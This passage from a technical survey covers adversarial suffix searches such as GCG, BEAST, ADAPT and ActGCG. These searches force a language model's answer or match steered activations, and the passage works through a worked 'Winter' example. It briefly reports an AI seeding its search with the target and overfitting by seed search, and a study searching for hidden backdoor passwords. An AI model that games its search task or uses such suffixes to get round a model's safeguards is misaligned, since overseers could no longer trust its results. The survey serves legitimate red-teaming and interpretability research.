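| Genetic algorithm (evolutionary search) | Target's log-probability | 10.5 |
| Random search | Target's log-probability | 12.3 |
| BEAST (beam search) | Target's log-probability and likely next tokens | 13.6 |

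Random targets are an unusually hard test, especially for BEAST, because likely text does little to produce an unlikely string. "Winter" is one word, and the model already gives it some probability as an answer. According to earlier research that Melamed and colleagues cite, searches succeed more easily when the target is short and resembles ordinary text. The gap between methods with and without gradients is therefore probably smaller for one-word answers.

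### ADAPT, a hybrid

Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different targets, and built ADAPT, which combines the two methods. Their targets were latents, which are directions in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to break activations down into many features, with only a few active at once).

ADAPT starts with three separate beam searches, which can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end. It takes the best prompts from each and improves them for 25 rounds. In each round, it either draws replacement tokens from a gradient-based shortlist, as GCG does, or samples them from the model's predictions, with equal probability. ADAPT reserves two places in the population for prompts from each beam search and gives the remaining places to the prompts that have improved most. This keeps near-copies of one early success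 from filling the population.

ADAPT found prompts with higher activations than GCG's for 70% of 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, higher than BEAST's for 84%, and higher than EPO's for 79%. EPO is an evolutionary method from Thompson and colleagues that rewards fluent text. Three raters, one of them an author, found ADAPT's prompts easier to interpret than GCG's. Adding a fluency reward to GCG lowered its activations and did not make its prompts noticeably clearer.

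Each of these searches took about 80 seconds. GCG ran for 50 steps, with 32 candidates per step for each of six prompts, far fewer than the 500 steps and 512 candidates per step that Zou and colleagues used. The results therefore favour ADAPT when time is short, but they don't establish that it would do better in a long search or in a search for a one-word answer.

### Predicting the gradient

If the gradient is only a rough guide, an approximation might do nearly as well. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's activations at layer 18, which the forward pass computes anyway. To fit the formula, the researchers ran ordinary GCG on 80 prompts for 25 steps each, recorded the true gradients, and added randomly altered copies of the suffixes, for 16,640 examples in all. The program still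 chooses the winner by its true loss, so a bad prediction can waste evaluations on poor candidates but doesn't change their scores.

In tests on three models, this version processed about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second as GCG and succeeded about as often. *White-to-Black* (2019) took a similar approach to HotFlip, which starts afresh on every text, by training a model that needed less compute on HotFlip's choices. Fitting a predictor takes time, and a different model, score or kind of prompt may need a new one, so it only saves time over many searches.

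The speed gain is surprisingly large for GCG. *Claudini* estimates that a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, which is less than 1% of the work in a step that tests 512 candidates. When each step tests hundreds of candidates, timing the backward pass and the candidate tests separately would show whether a predictor is worth training. Probe sampling reduces the work of testing candidates by screening them with a small model before the large one scores them. It slightly outperformed plain GCG on the random targets, with an average loss of 4.1.

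### Choosing the settings

A short suffix is a sensible start. When Shin and colleagues searched for triggers that would make a model recall facts, going from five tokens to seven raised accuracy only from 42.9% to 43.3%. In the prompts that Melamed and colleagues studied, one token had most of the influence. A longer suffix gives the search more freedom, but it also leaves room for a blunt instruction such as "reply Winter". Researchers asked GPT-5.5 to design better search methods. In the random-token task, the whole 10-token target fit inside the 15-token suffix, so GPT-5.5 started its search from a copy of the target. The researchers excluded the result.

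Evaluating more candidates per step makes each step more reliable, but leaves fewer steps for the same amount of computation. A longer shortlist protects against misrankings like the one with "July", but also lets in more useless tokens.

Tuning these settings can matter as much as choosing a better algorithm. In *Claudini*, 100 automatic tuning trials reduced plain GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, close to the best untuned method's 3.23. But good settings for one model may be bad for another. The trials used Qwen-2.5-7B, where they cut ADC's loss from 8.62 to 5.24, but the tuned settings raised its loss on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89. New algorithms' performance also varies between models. One that Claude Opus 4.6 developed from ADC had an average loss of 1.85, well below that of every existing method, but did slightly worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B.

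GCG makes random choices, so two runs from the same starting suffix can produce very different results. Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from each of two starting prompts. The best and worst results typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from model-written text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Restarting several times with different random seeds and starting text therefore makes sense. An alternative is to change a few tokens at random whenever the search stalls, and then continue.

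Any report of the results should include the number of runs, because more runs make at least one success more likely. If a single run succeeds 30% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will succeed. Trying many seeds can also produce a suffix that works only on the case used in the search. In another of the *Claudini* experiments, Claude ran out of real improvements and began searching over seeds and restarting from its previous best suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the results on new cases did not improve.

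Using separate questions for the search and the final test guards against this. Shin and colleagues used one batch of examples to compute the gradient, a second to compare replacements, and a third to choose the final prompt. To find a suffix that works on several questions, Zou and colleagues summed the gradients and losses across them. They got better results by starting with one question and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

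The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. *PromptCOS* (2025) stops when a full pass over all positions brings no improvement. That rule works better for a search that visits positions in order than for GCG, because GCG tests a random sample of replacements and may have missed a good one. Both rules can let a search run too long. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, the suffix's success on models outside the search rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the models used in the search levelled off. A better rule for one-word answers is to check the suffix regularly on paraphrases that the search doesn't use, and stop when it gives the right answer on them with a comfortable margin.

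Numerical precision can also decide which candidate wins. To save memory, many people run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. Late in a search, when replacements bring small gains, the program may be choosing between ties or following rounding errors. One compromise is to search in bfloat16 and rescore the best few suffixes in 32-bit precision. The winner also needs testing at the precision at which it will be used, since a tiny margin can disappear there.

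### Checking that the suffix survives as text

The search produces a list of tokens, but a user types text, which a program called a tokeniser splits into tokens. These may differ from the tokens the search chose. For example, if the search puts "Win" next to "ter", the tokeniser may turn the resulting text, "Winter", into a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the search scored, and the suffix may stop working.

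To check, the program converts the suffix to text, inserts it into the full prompt with the question and the chat template, tokenises the whole prompt again, and compares the result with the original token list. Checking the suffix alone isn't enough, because its first or last token can merge with the text next to it. It is best to check during the search, before the program selects a winning candidate. If the check happens only at the end, the best suffix may fail, and its near-copies may fail for the same reason. The program should also exclude control tokens, such as the markers in the chat template, because many services don't let users enter them.

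Published comparisons don't always apply these rules to the suffix. In the random-token task, *Claudini* excluded targets that failed the check but let the suffix contain any tokens. The gradient-prediction experiments didn't filter tokens either. Some of the suffixes they scored may therefore be impossible to type. Skipping the filter is still reasonable for comparing algorithms, and for studying a model whose weights are available, because the experimenter can feed it the token list directly.

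## Scoring the activations

The same search methods can score prompts using the activation vector at some layer and position instead of the output probabilities. In the season example, the score should reward suffixes that make the model represent cold, whatever it then answers.

### Projection, cosine and distance

Let $h$ be the activation at the chosen layer and position, $v$ the direction for cold and $t$ a target activation. The usual scores are the projection, the cosine similarity and the squared distance:

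$$\text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \text{squared distance} = \|h - t\|^2$$

The program maximises the projection or the cosine, or minimises the distance. A natural target is the activation that steering would produce, $t = h_0 + \alpha v$, where $h_0$ is the activation with no suffix.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and $v = (1, 0)$. The first number measures cold, and the second stands for everything else, such as the topic of the question. Without a suffix, the activation is $(1, 2)$. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ gives the target $(4, 2)$.

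| Activation | Projection | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), no suffix | 1 | 0.45 | 9 |
| (4, 2), the target | 4 | 0.89 | 0 |
| (8, 4), the target doubled | 8 | 0.89 | 20 |
| (4, 8), cold plus unrelated content | 4 | 0.45 | 36 |
| (1, 0), unrelated content removed | 1 | 1.00 | 13 |

The projection depends only on the first number, so $(4, 2)$ and $(4, 8)$ get the same score. It also has no upper limit, so $(8, 4)$ scores higher than the target and $(80, 40)$ would score higher still.

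The cosine doesn't depend on the activation's length. It is highest for $(1, 0)$, which is no colder than the activation without a suffix. The suffix that produced it only removed everything else, possibly including the question. The activation $(4, 8)$ is four times as cold as the one without a suffix, but its cosine is no higher.

The squared distance penalises every departure from the target, including harmless ones. It ranks the activation with no suffix at all above each of the last three in the table. Splitting the distance into the part along $v$ and the remainder shows why:

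$$\|h - t\|^2 = (p_h - p_t)^2 + \|h_\perp - t_\perp\|^2$$

Here $p$ is the projection and $\perp$ marks what remains after subtracting the part along $v$. An activation in Pythia-12B has 5,120 numbers, so the first term covers one dimension and the second covers 5,119. Any suffix adds its own content, so the second term can dominate even when the suffix produces exactly the right amount of cold. The benefit is that a low score means the model is close to a state in which it still represents the question. A designer could balance these effects by giving the two terms different weights.

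It is debatable whether the score should depend on an activation's length. Most current models rescale an activation before each layer uses it, so the next layer receives much the same input from $(8, 4)$ as from $(4, 2)$, which favours the cosine. But each layer adds its output to the original, unscaled vector, and the same output changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

Raw projections are also hard to compare between directions, because some directions are much easier to move along than others. Thompson and colleagues therefore measured projections in standard deviations above the average for 1,024 random prompts. They searched for prompts with a high projection on each of 50 random directions at each of seven layers in Pythia-12B. The search moved activations least in the middle layers. It reached higher projections than the best passages in 100 million tokens of ordinary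 text, but only with very unnatural prompts. Among reasonably fluent prompts, passages from the ordinary text scored slightly higher.

### Choosing the position

Attention brings in information only from the same or earlier positions, so a suffix can't change any activation that comes before it. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, state that the earliest position in the score must not precede the first token the search may change. The score can therefore use the suffix, the template tokens after it, and the reply. The suffix and the reply are poor places to measure because their tokens change between candidates. The template tokens are always the same, and the last of them is normally the answer position.

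Even neighbouring template tokens can give very different results. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, built directions for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B from prompts with and without an opening such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." They took the activations from one of four template tokens at the end of each prompt and tested the directions by steering. With the marker that opens the assistant's header, steering worked for 74.5% of the fears in their test set, compared with 9% to 12% for each of the other three tokens. But for moods, the opening marker gave 72.5% and the marker that closes the header gave 99%. Choosing the token at each layer that attended most to the opening sentence gave 78.2% across all concepts, compared with 61.3% for the best single token.

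Someone who built a cold direction from the wrong token could therefore run a successful search towards a vector that doesn't change the model's replies. Steering takes much less compute than a search, so it makes sense to steer with directions from several template tokens first and search only with one that changes the replies.

Scoring only a few positions just before the reply is less restrictive than it sounds. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered models only for a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply. Steering fewer tokens requires a larger factor, though. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used factors of up to 5 for a Gemma model when adding the vector to every prompt token, and up to 50 when adding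 it only to the last. For a Llama model, the maximums were 5 and 80. A value of $\alpha$ that worked for steering a whole prompt may therefore give far too weak a target at a single position.

### Choosing the layer

The best layer depends on the question as well as the concept. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) used questions with two possible answers, "(A)" and "(B)", so their results are unusually relevant to one-word answers. For each question, they measured at every layer how steeply the difference between the two log-probabilities rose with steering strength. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best single layer for the whole dataset in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. Picking the best layer for each question increased this slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Some of that gain is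 luck, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. But a small network trained to predict the layer for new questions also beat the fixed choice, so the variation is partly real.

Activations that match at one layer may not match at later ones, because later layers at the answer position can still attend to the suffix, whose activations are very different from those in a steered run without a suffix. Heyman and Vandeputte separate the effect a prompt has built up by a given layer from the contribution it makes at that layer, and note that steering one layer can fully replace a prompt only if the prompt has no further effect afterwards. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, Winninger and colleagues found that when they scored only layer 5, the search moved the activations as intended at that layer, but the following layers moved them back. Scoring layers 5,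 10 and 14 together kept them in place.

### ActGCG: matching a steered activation

Akar found the German suffixes mentioned earlier with ActGCG, a version of GCG that uses a squared-distance score over several layers and positions. Its first step is to build a direction for German at each of four layers, by subtracting the average activation for English questions and answers from the average for their German counterparts. For every test prompt, the program then runs the model with no suffix, adds $\alpha v_\ell$ at all the template tokens between the user's text and the reply, and records the resulting activations as the target. Finally it searches for a suffix $s$ that minimises

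$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \big\| a_{\ell,p}(x, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\|^2$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a_{\ell,p}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and template position $p$, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is its target. In Gemma-2-2B the layers were 10, 14, 18 and 22 out of 26. The search started from 20 copies of the letter "x" and ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates each. The sum gives all four layers equal weight, so the layers with the longest activations, probably the later ones, count most.

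Akar compared ActGCG with ordinary GCG, which targeted the opening "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). Two further versions used a cosine score from Winninger and colleagues' code. One computed the score only at the last token, as the original does, and the other computed it at all the template tokens. A language-detection program checked the replies to 30 English prompts.

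| Method | German replies, Gemma-2-2B | German replies, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the template tokens, no suffix | 90.0% | not reported |
| ActGCG | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Cosine, all template tokens | 53.3% | not reported |
| Cosine, last token | 40.0% | not reported |
| GCG with a fixed German phrase | 36.7% | 83.3% |

ActGCG did much better than the alternatives on Gemma-2-2B, but the samples are small. A result of 26 in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%, and most of the runs used a single random seed. In a separate test with $\alpha = 1$, switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit precision raised ActGCG's rate from 53.3% to 70%, which Akar considers within the variation between seeds. By that standard, the difference between the two cosine versions means little, but ActGCG's lead over both is probably real.

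It is less clear whether the squared distance explains the better result. Akar tried nine steering strengths on the same 30 prompts and kept $\alpha = 2$ because it gave the most German. With $\alpha = 1$, ActGCG scored 53.3%, no better than the cosine at the template tokens. The cosine runs also used $\alpha = 2$, but in the cosine formula $\alpha$ sets the target cosine. If 2 went into that formula, the target was impossible, since a cosine can't exceed 1, and the search would have pushed the cosine as high as it could. The experiment would then have compared a tuned squared-distance target with a cosine score that had no usable target. A fair test would tune each score on one set of prompts and compare them on another.

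The comparison with ordinary GCG has a different problem. GCG optimised for one particular German phrase, while the judge accepted any German. Many suffixes that would have produced German replies probably scored badly because the replies began with other words. On Qwen3-1.7B the same phrase did much better, and the gap between the methods shrank to four prompts out of 30. Akar suggests trying a range of German phrases as targets. With a one-word answer, the answer score measures exactly what the experimenter wants, so there's little reason to expect activation matching to beat ordinary GCG by 50 percentage points.

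Language is also easy to steer because it shows in every word of a reply, and once the first few words are German, the rest tends to follow. Whether a model says "Winter" or "Autumn" depends on a few logits at one position, and a suffix that gets close to the target activations might still leave those logits in the wrong order. When Akar tried another behaviour, the searches reached similar losses but changed the replies much less often, so a low distance doesn't guarantee that the reply will change.

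### Soft prompts

Akar replaced the 20 suffix tokens with a soft prompt and optimised it by gradient descent towards the same targets, to find out how much closer a prompt could get to them without being restricted to real tokens.

| Model and strength | Real tokens | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, $\alpha = 1$ | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, $\alpha = 2$ | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, $\alpha = 1$ | 80.0% | 93.3% |
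| Qwen3-1.7B, $\alpha = 2$ | 96.7% | 70.0% |

At the lower strength, the soft prompts did far better than the token search on Gemma-2-2B, so the target was good enough but the token search didn't reach it. A stronger target may help a token search because going partway to a distant target moves the activation as far as reaching a nearer one.

On Qwen3-1.7B at the higher strength, the soft prompt did worse than real tokens, although soft prompts match their targets more closely. Many of the replies were empty. Akar attributes this to the vector being too strong and pushing the activations to values where the model couldn't produce text. If so, the token search succeeded partly because it couldn't reach its target. A smaller distance to the target therefore isn't always better, and it helps to read the replies as the score improves.

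Akar converted the soft prompts back into text by replacing each vector with the real token nearest to it in cosine similarity, but the resulting suffixes produced no German.

### Transfer and recovered vectors

Each suffix so far was made for a single prompt. Akar also searched for one suffix that would work on 20 prompts, then tried it on 30 new prompts and on other models.

| Model used in the search | 20 search prompts | 30 new prompts | Similar or smaller model | Larger model |
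|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 73.3% | 65% (Gemma-1.1-2B) | 5% (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 80% | 95% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 60% (Qwen3-4B) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 96.7% | 95% (Llama-3.2-1B) | not tested |

On a larger model, the Gemma suffix produced German on one prompt in 20. A suffix that plainly asked for German should work at least as well there as on the original model, so this one probably relied on something specific to the original model.

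Akar then turned suffixes back into steering vectors. For each of the 30 Gemma-2-2B prompts, Akar subtracted the activations without the suffix from those with it, at the same layers and template tokens. Adding the average difference to the model without a suffix produced German replies 66.7% of the time, and doubling it raised this to 80%. Using each prompt's own difference worked less well, giving 50%, or 63.3% when doubled. Averaging probably removes what is specific to each suffix and keeps what the suffixes share. However, the average came from the same 30 prompts it was tested on, so it may do worse on new ones.

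The vector recovered from each suffix did worse than the suffix itself, which suggests that the template tokens don't account for the whole effect. A suffix stays in the context, where the model can attend to it while writing every word of its reply, but the vector changes only the few positions before the reply.

### Would a plain request do as well?

The obvious alternative to a searched suffix is the sentence "Please answer in German". Akar started the search from this sentence instead of the row of x's, and the final rates hardly changed. They stayed at 86.7% on Gemma-2-2B and 100% on Llama-3.2-3B, and fell slightly on two Qwen3 models. But Akar didn't report how the sentence performs before the search alters it. These models can follow simple instructions, so it might well match or beat ActGCG.

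Another of Akar's experiments suggests the same thing. Halfway through the search for a shared suffix, GPT-5.5 rewrote the unreadable string as fluent text of the same length, and the search continued from there. On new prompts, the rate for Gemma-2-2B rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 100% on new prompts, compared with 5% on the search prompts with the earlier suffix. Yet the activations ended about as far from the target as they had without the rewrite, as one would expect if the rewritten suffix was simply an instruction to reply in German.

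The missing baseline, a plain request for German, is easy to run, and it would be worth measuring the distance from its activations to the steered target as well as checking the replies. If the request produced German while its activations stayed far from the target, closeness to the target isn't necessary for the behaviour. If its activations came close, the steering vector and the request may put the model into much the same state. The equivalent in the season example would be to score the activations for "reply Winter" before searching for a better prompt.

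### Why no prompt matches exactly

Mishra and colleagues proved that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation, so ActGCG seems to be searching for something that doesn't exist. Their proof extends a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), who showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

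A model with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the idea. Suppose one prompt produces the activation $\theta$, another produces $\theta^2$, and the steering vector is $\theta^3$. Steering the first prompt gives $\theta + \theta^3$. This equals the second prompt's activation only if

$$\theta + \theta^3 = \theta^2$$

and the only real solution is $\theta = 0$. If the weight comes at random from a continuous range, the probability that it is exactly 0 is zero.

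The full proof applies the same reasoning to billions of weights. It treats the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's ordinary activation as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. So one example of weights that give a distance above zero proves that the function is not zero everywhere. Mishra and colleagues construct such examples by hand. In one, they switch off everything except the vectors that encode position, so an activation depends only on the length of the prompt.

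That covers randomly chosen weights, but training changes them. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a step of gradient descent almost never maps a region with volume to one with zero volume, so the weights still avoid the exceptional set after any finite number of steps. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so their zero probabilities still add up to zero.

Using the difference between two prompts' activations as the steering vector would make the activations match at one position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the two runs then almost surely differ at the next.

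"Almost surely" refers here to the random weights that training starts from. The proof also requires smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and at least two prompts on each side of the contrast that defines the vector. The prompts on each side must vary in length and must not all have the same token at any position. Chat templates break the last condition as stated, since every prompt begins and ends with the same markers. This looks repairable, because markers common to both sides should cancel in the subtraction. The theorem is also about steering at every token, while Akar steers only at the template tokens. This gap matters for ActGCG, but the same argument probably works for template tokens too.

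Assuming exact arithmetic is a bigger idealisation. A fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many activations, so if prompts could be long enough, some would have to produce the same activation. Mishra and colleagues repeated their inversion experiment on a model with its weights compressed to four bits, and the steered activations still matched no token.

Unlike the theorem, those experiments indicate how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. When SipIt, the inversion algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, found no match for a steered activation, Mishra and colleagues made it take the nearest token at each position. In most cases this recovered the original prompt, to which the model gave its unsteered answer. So the steered activations were far from those of any token, but nearer to the original prompt's than to any others. SipIt assumes that the matching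 prompt has the same length as the original, so the test does not cover prompts with a suffix added.

Mishra and colleagues also tried some longer prompts. Adding many worked examples to the prompt of Llama-3.2-1B made its replies resemble the steered ones but moved its activations further from the steered activations. In another test, the model copied a steered reply word for word when told to, yet its activations at those words still didn't match. They also optimised soft prompts of up to 15 vectors, which the theorem doesn't cover, and these failed to reproduce the steered replies. Akar's soft prompts succeeded at the easier task of getting the model to produce any German at all.

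### Near matches

A near match can be enough because many different activations lead to the same word. In the earlier two-number example of a "Yes" or "No" answer, the activation after the last layer was $(5, 0.5)$, the gap was 1.5, and the difference between the two token vectors was $(0, 3)$, which has length 3. Moving the activation by a distance $d$ changes the gap by at most $3d$, so any activation less than 0.5 away still favours "Yes". If steering had produced $(5, 0.5)$, the theorem would rule out a prompt that lands exactly on that point but would allow prompts that land anywhere else within that distance.

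An activation close enough to the target gives the same answer, but one far from the target can too. At $(500, 0.5)$ the gap is still 1.5, because the first number doesn't affect it. The copied reply could therefore have the right words and the wrong activations.

The theorem would hold whether the nearest prompt were a billionth of a unit or a thousand units from the steered activation. In practice, that distance matters relative to the distance at which the answer changes. Akar reports how far the loss fell but not how much of the remaining error the model could tolerate. One could estimate this tolerance by adding random vectors of increasing length to the steered activations until the replies stop being German.

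Zhu and Zhu proved an exact result in the opposite direction, from prompting to steering. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it can attend to. Suppose the last token of a question has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and an extra prompt token has a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Together they act like one token with a weight of 4 and a value of $(1 \times 2 + 3 \times 6)/4 = 5$. Under certain conditions, steering the question's last token can give it exactly that combined weight and value, so the head's output is the same as if the extra token were there. The main condition is that some change to the token must alter its weight without altering its value. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because steering can use any vector, whereas a prompt has to come from a finite list. The result is also much narrower. It covers one head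 at one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed, and the match is exact only for some of the activations that might attend to the token. For the others, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that set, and it is generally larger for longer prompts.

Mishra and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more strongly than the theorem allows, as when they write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. If behaviour means the text of the reply, Akar's German suffixes are a counterexample. Their narrower warning, that producing a behaviour by steering doesn't prove some prompt would produce it, is sound. Winninger and colleagues had suspected in 2025 that steering could create activations no input can produce. In their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, steered activations stayed separate from ordinary ones through the later layers, while those from suffixes found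 by search ended up among the ordinary ones. The German example doesn't show how widely the warning applies, because a model that speaks German will do so when asked. A harder test would use a steering vector for something that no straightforward request produces, and check whether a suffix could still get close enough.

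## Combining the answer score and the activation score

A suffix can make the model answer "Winter" without representing cold, and it can make the model represent cold without producing "Winter". The simplest way to ask for both is to add the two scores, usually with a penalty for gibberish. For a suffix $s$, the general objective is

$$J(s) = \log p_t(s) + \lambda\, a(s) - \mu\, U(s)$$

Here $\log p_t$ is the target log-probability and $a$ is the projection onto the cold direction. $U$ is the suffix's unlikelihood, the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each suffix token given the text before it. The designer chooses the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

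The activation term can also guide a search that makes no progress using the answer score alone. Graham and colleagues trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a password, then searched for the password by raising the logits of the bad behaviour. The search found a one-token password in about 5% of cases and never found a longer one, probably because the search gets no reward for finding part of a password. An activation score can reward partial progress if the model builds up a representation gradually.

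### When a weighted sum misses the best suffix

Suppose a search for "Winter" turns up three suffixes, and $\mu$ is zero for now. The numbers are invented.

| Suffix | Log-probability | Probability | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which names the answer | -0.05 | 95% | 0.5 |
| B, which describes frost | -0.44 | 64% | 2 |
| C, word salad | -3.44 | 3% | 6 |

The designer wants B. B beats A when $-0.44 + 2\lambda > -0.05 + 0.5\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be above 0.26. B beats C when $-0.44 + 2\lambda > -3.44 + 6\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be below 0.75. The search returns A if $\lambda$ is below 0.26 and C if it is above 0.75.

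Now suppose C has a projection of 14. B still needs a $\lambda$ above 0.26 to beat A, but it now needs one below 0.25 to beat C, so no weight selects it. Using A eight times in nine and C once in nine would give an average projection of 2, the same as B's, and an average log-probability of -0.43, slightly better than B's. No single suffix achieves this, but the average has a higher weighted sum than B at every weight, so either A or C must too.

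The problem is well known in optimisation. A suffix is Pareto-optimal if no other suffix improves one score without worsening the other, and A, B and C all qualify. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls an option "supported" if some weighting selects it, and notes that weighted sums can miss unsupported options when the options are discrete, as suffixes are. Trying more values of $\lambda$ won't find them. In combinatorial problems, the number of unsupported options may grow exponentially with problem size, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025).

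The same failure can occur in smooth problems. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is $x = \pi/6$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $x = \pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ for every $c$ above 1, which keeps $\sin x$ much further below the limit than necessary.

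*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), a paper on structural design, points out that a weighted sum can still reach such points if the solver stops at a local optimum. GCG often stops at one, so it might return B even when C has a projection of 14. But this would happen only because it hadn't found A or C, and a longer search could replace B with either.

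### Setting the weight

The two scores have different units. Log-probability is on a fixed scale, while projections depend on the length of the activation vectors at the chosen layer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, one extra unit of projection raises the objective as much as multiplying the target's probability by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. At a layer where all projections were ten times as large, the same weight would count the activation score ten times as heavily. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, Cardoso and colleagues found that the strongest activations of latents were typically much higher in later layers.

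One way to set $\lambda$ is to measure how much each score varies over a sample of suffixes and divide:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \log p_t}{\text{standard deviation of } a}$$

For A, B and C the standard deviations are 1.51 and 2.32, so $\lambda$ is 0.65 and B wins. With C at 14, the projection's standard deviation rises to 6.04 and $\lambda$ falls to 0.25. B then loses, and would lose at any other weight too. In practice, the sample might be a few hundred one-token variations on the starting suffix, because the search will compare those first.

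It's safer to measure the spreads once and then keep $\lambda$ fixed. Late in a search, almost every candidate may give "Winter" a probability near 99%. Rescaling by the tiny spread in answer scores would then make trivial differences in those scores count as much as substantial differences in projection.

The designer can also set $\lambda$ to the length of the answer score's gradient divided by the length of the projection's gradient, so that both have a similar influence on which tokens GCG shortlists. If $\lambda$ is then fixed, the balance won't last, because the answer gradient shrinks as the target becomes likely, and the search may end up choosing its shortlist almost entirely by projection. This is partly desirable, since by then the answer needs little more help, and the answer gradient grows again if a replacement makes "Winter" less likely. Recalculating $\lambda$ at every step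 would keep the balance, but it would also keep pushing up a probability that is already high enough.

The two gradients can also conflict. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the gradient of the log-probability is $(2, 0.1)$ and the gradient of the projection is $(-2, 0.1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, they add up to $(0, 0.2)$. The large components cancel, and GCG ranks tokens by the small remainder, which may be mostly estimation error. GCG still computes the true score of each candidate it tests, so the conflict affects only which tokens it proposes. Taking half of the shortlist from each gradient would avoid the cancellation.

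Thompson and colleagues faced a similar choice with the fluency term. An earlier method, AutoDAN, handles fluency separately from the gradient when it selects tokens. They thought separate handling was probably more reliable, but used the gradient of the whole objective to avoid tuning another setting.

If the gradients conflict throughout the search, the designer's theory may be wrong. Perhaps a model that represents cold leans towards "Summer".

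### Caps, constraints, stages and fronts

Several alternatives to a plain weighted sum select B in the example, even when C has a projection of 14.

| Method | Result with C at 6 | Result with C at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B if $\lambda$ is between 0.26 and 0.75 | Never B |
| Projection capped at 2 | B if $\lambda$ is above 0.26 | B if $\lambda$ is above 0.26 |
| Projection capped at 2 and probability at 50% | B for any positive $\lambda$ | B for any positive $\lambda$ |
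| Projection of at least 1.5, then highest log-probability | B | B |
| Probability multiplied by projection | B | B |
| Pareto front | A, B and C | A, B and C |

Capping the activation score at 2, by replacing $a$ with $\min(a, 2)$, gives B and C the same activation score, so B leads C by 3 at every weight. A still wins when $\lambda$ is below 0.26, because the cap doesn't stop a suffix from naming the answer. But the designer can now raise $\lambda$ well above 0.26 without C winning. The capped term equals $2 - \max(0,\, 2 - a)$, so it penalises only activation scores below 2. Ramirez and colleagues criticise weighted sums but exempt penalties that apply only to violations.

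Capping the answer score as well makes the result much less sensitive to $\lambda$. With the probability capped at 50%, A and B tie on the answer, B and C tie on activation, and B scores highest overall at any positive weight. But all suffixes above both caps get the same score, so we need another criterion, such as fluency, to choose between them.

A sensible cap is the projection reached by ordinary sentences about cold. Setting it too low can reward the wrong concept. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example". They found that activations above 5 almost always came from such phrases, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. A cap at 4 would have given many of those prompts full credit.

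**Hard constraints.** The program can set a floor on the projection instead of weighting it, and choose the suffix with the highest log-probability among those that meet the floor. Any floor above 0.5 and up to 2 selects B. Requiring a probability of at least 50% and then maximising the projection also selects B. Both are examples of the $\varepsilon$-constraint method, which can reach every Pareto-optimal option, including those that weighted sums miss.

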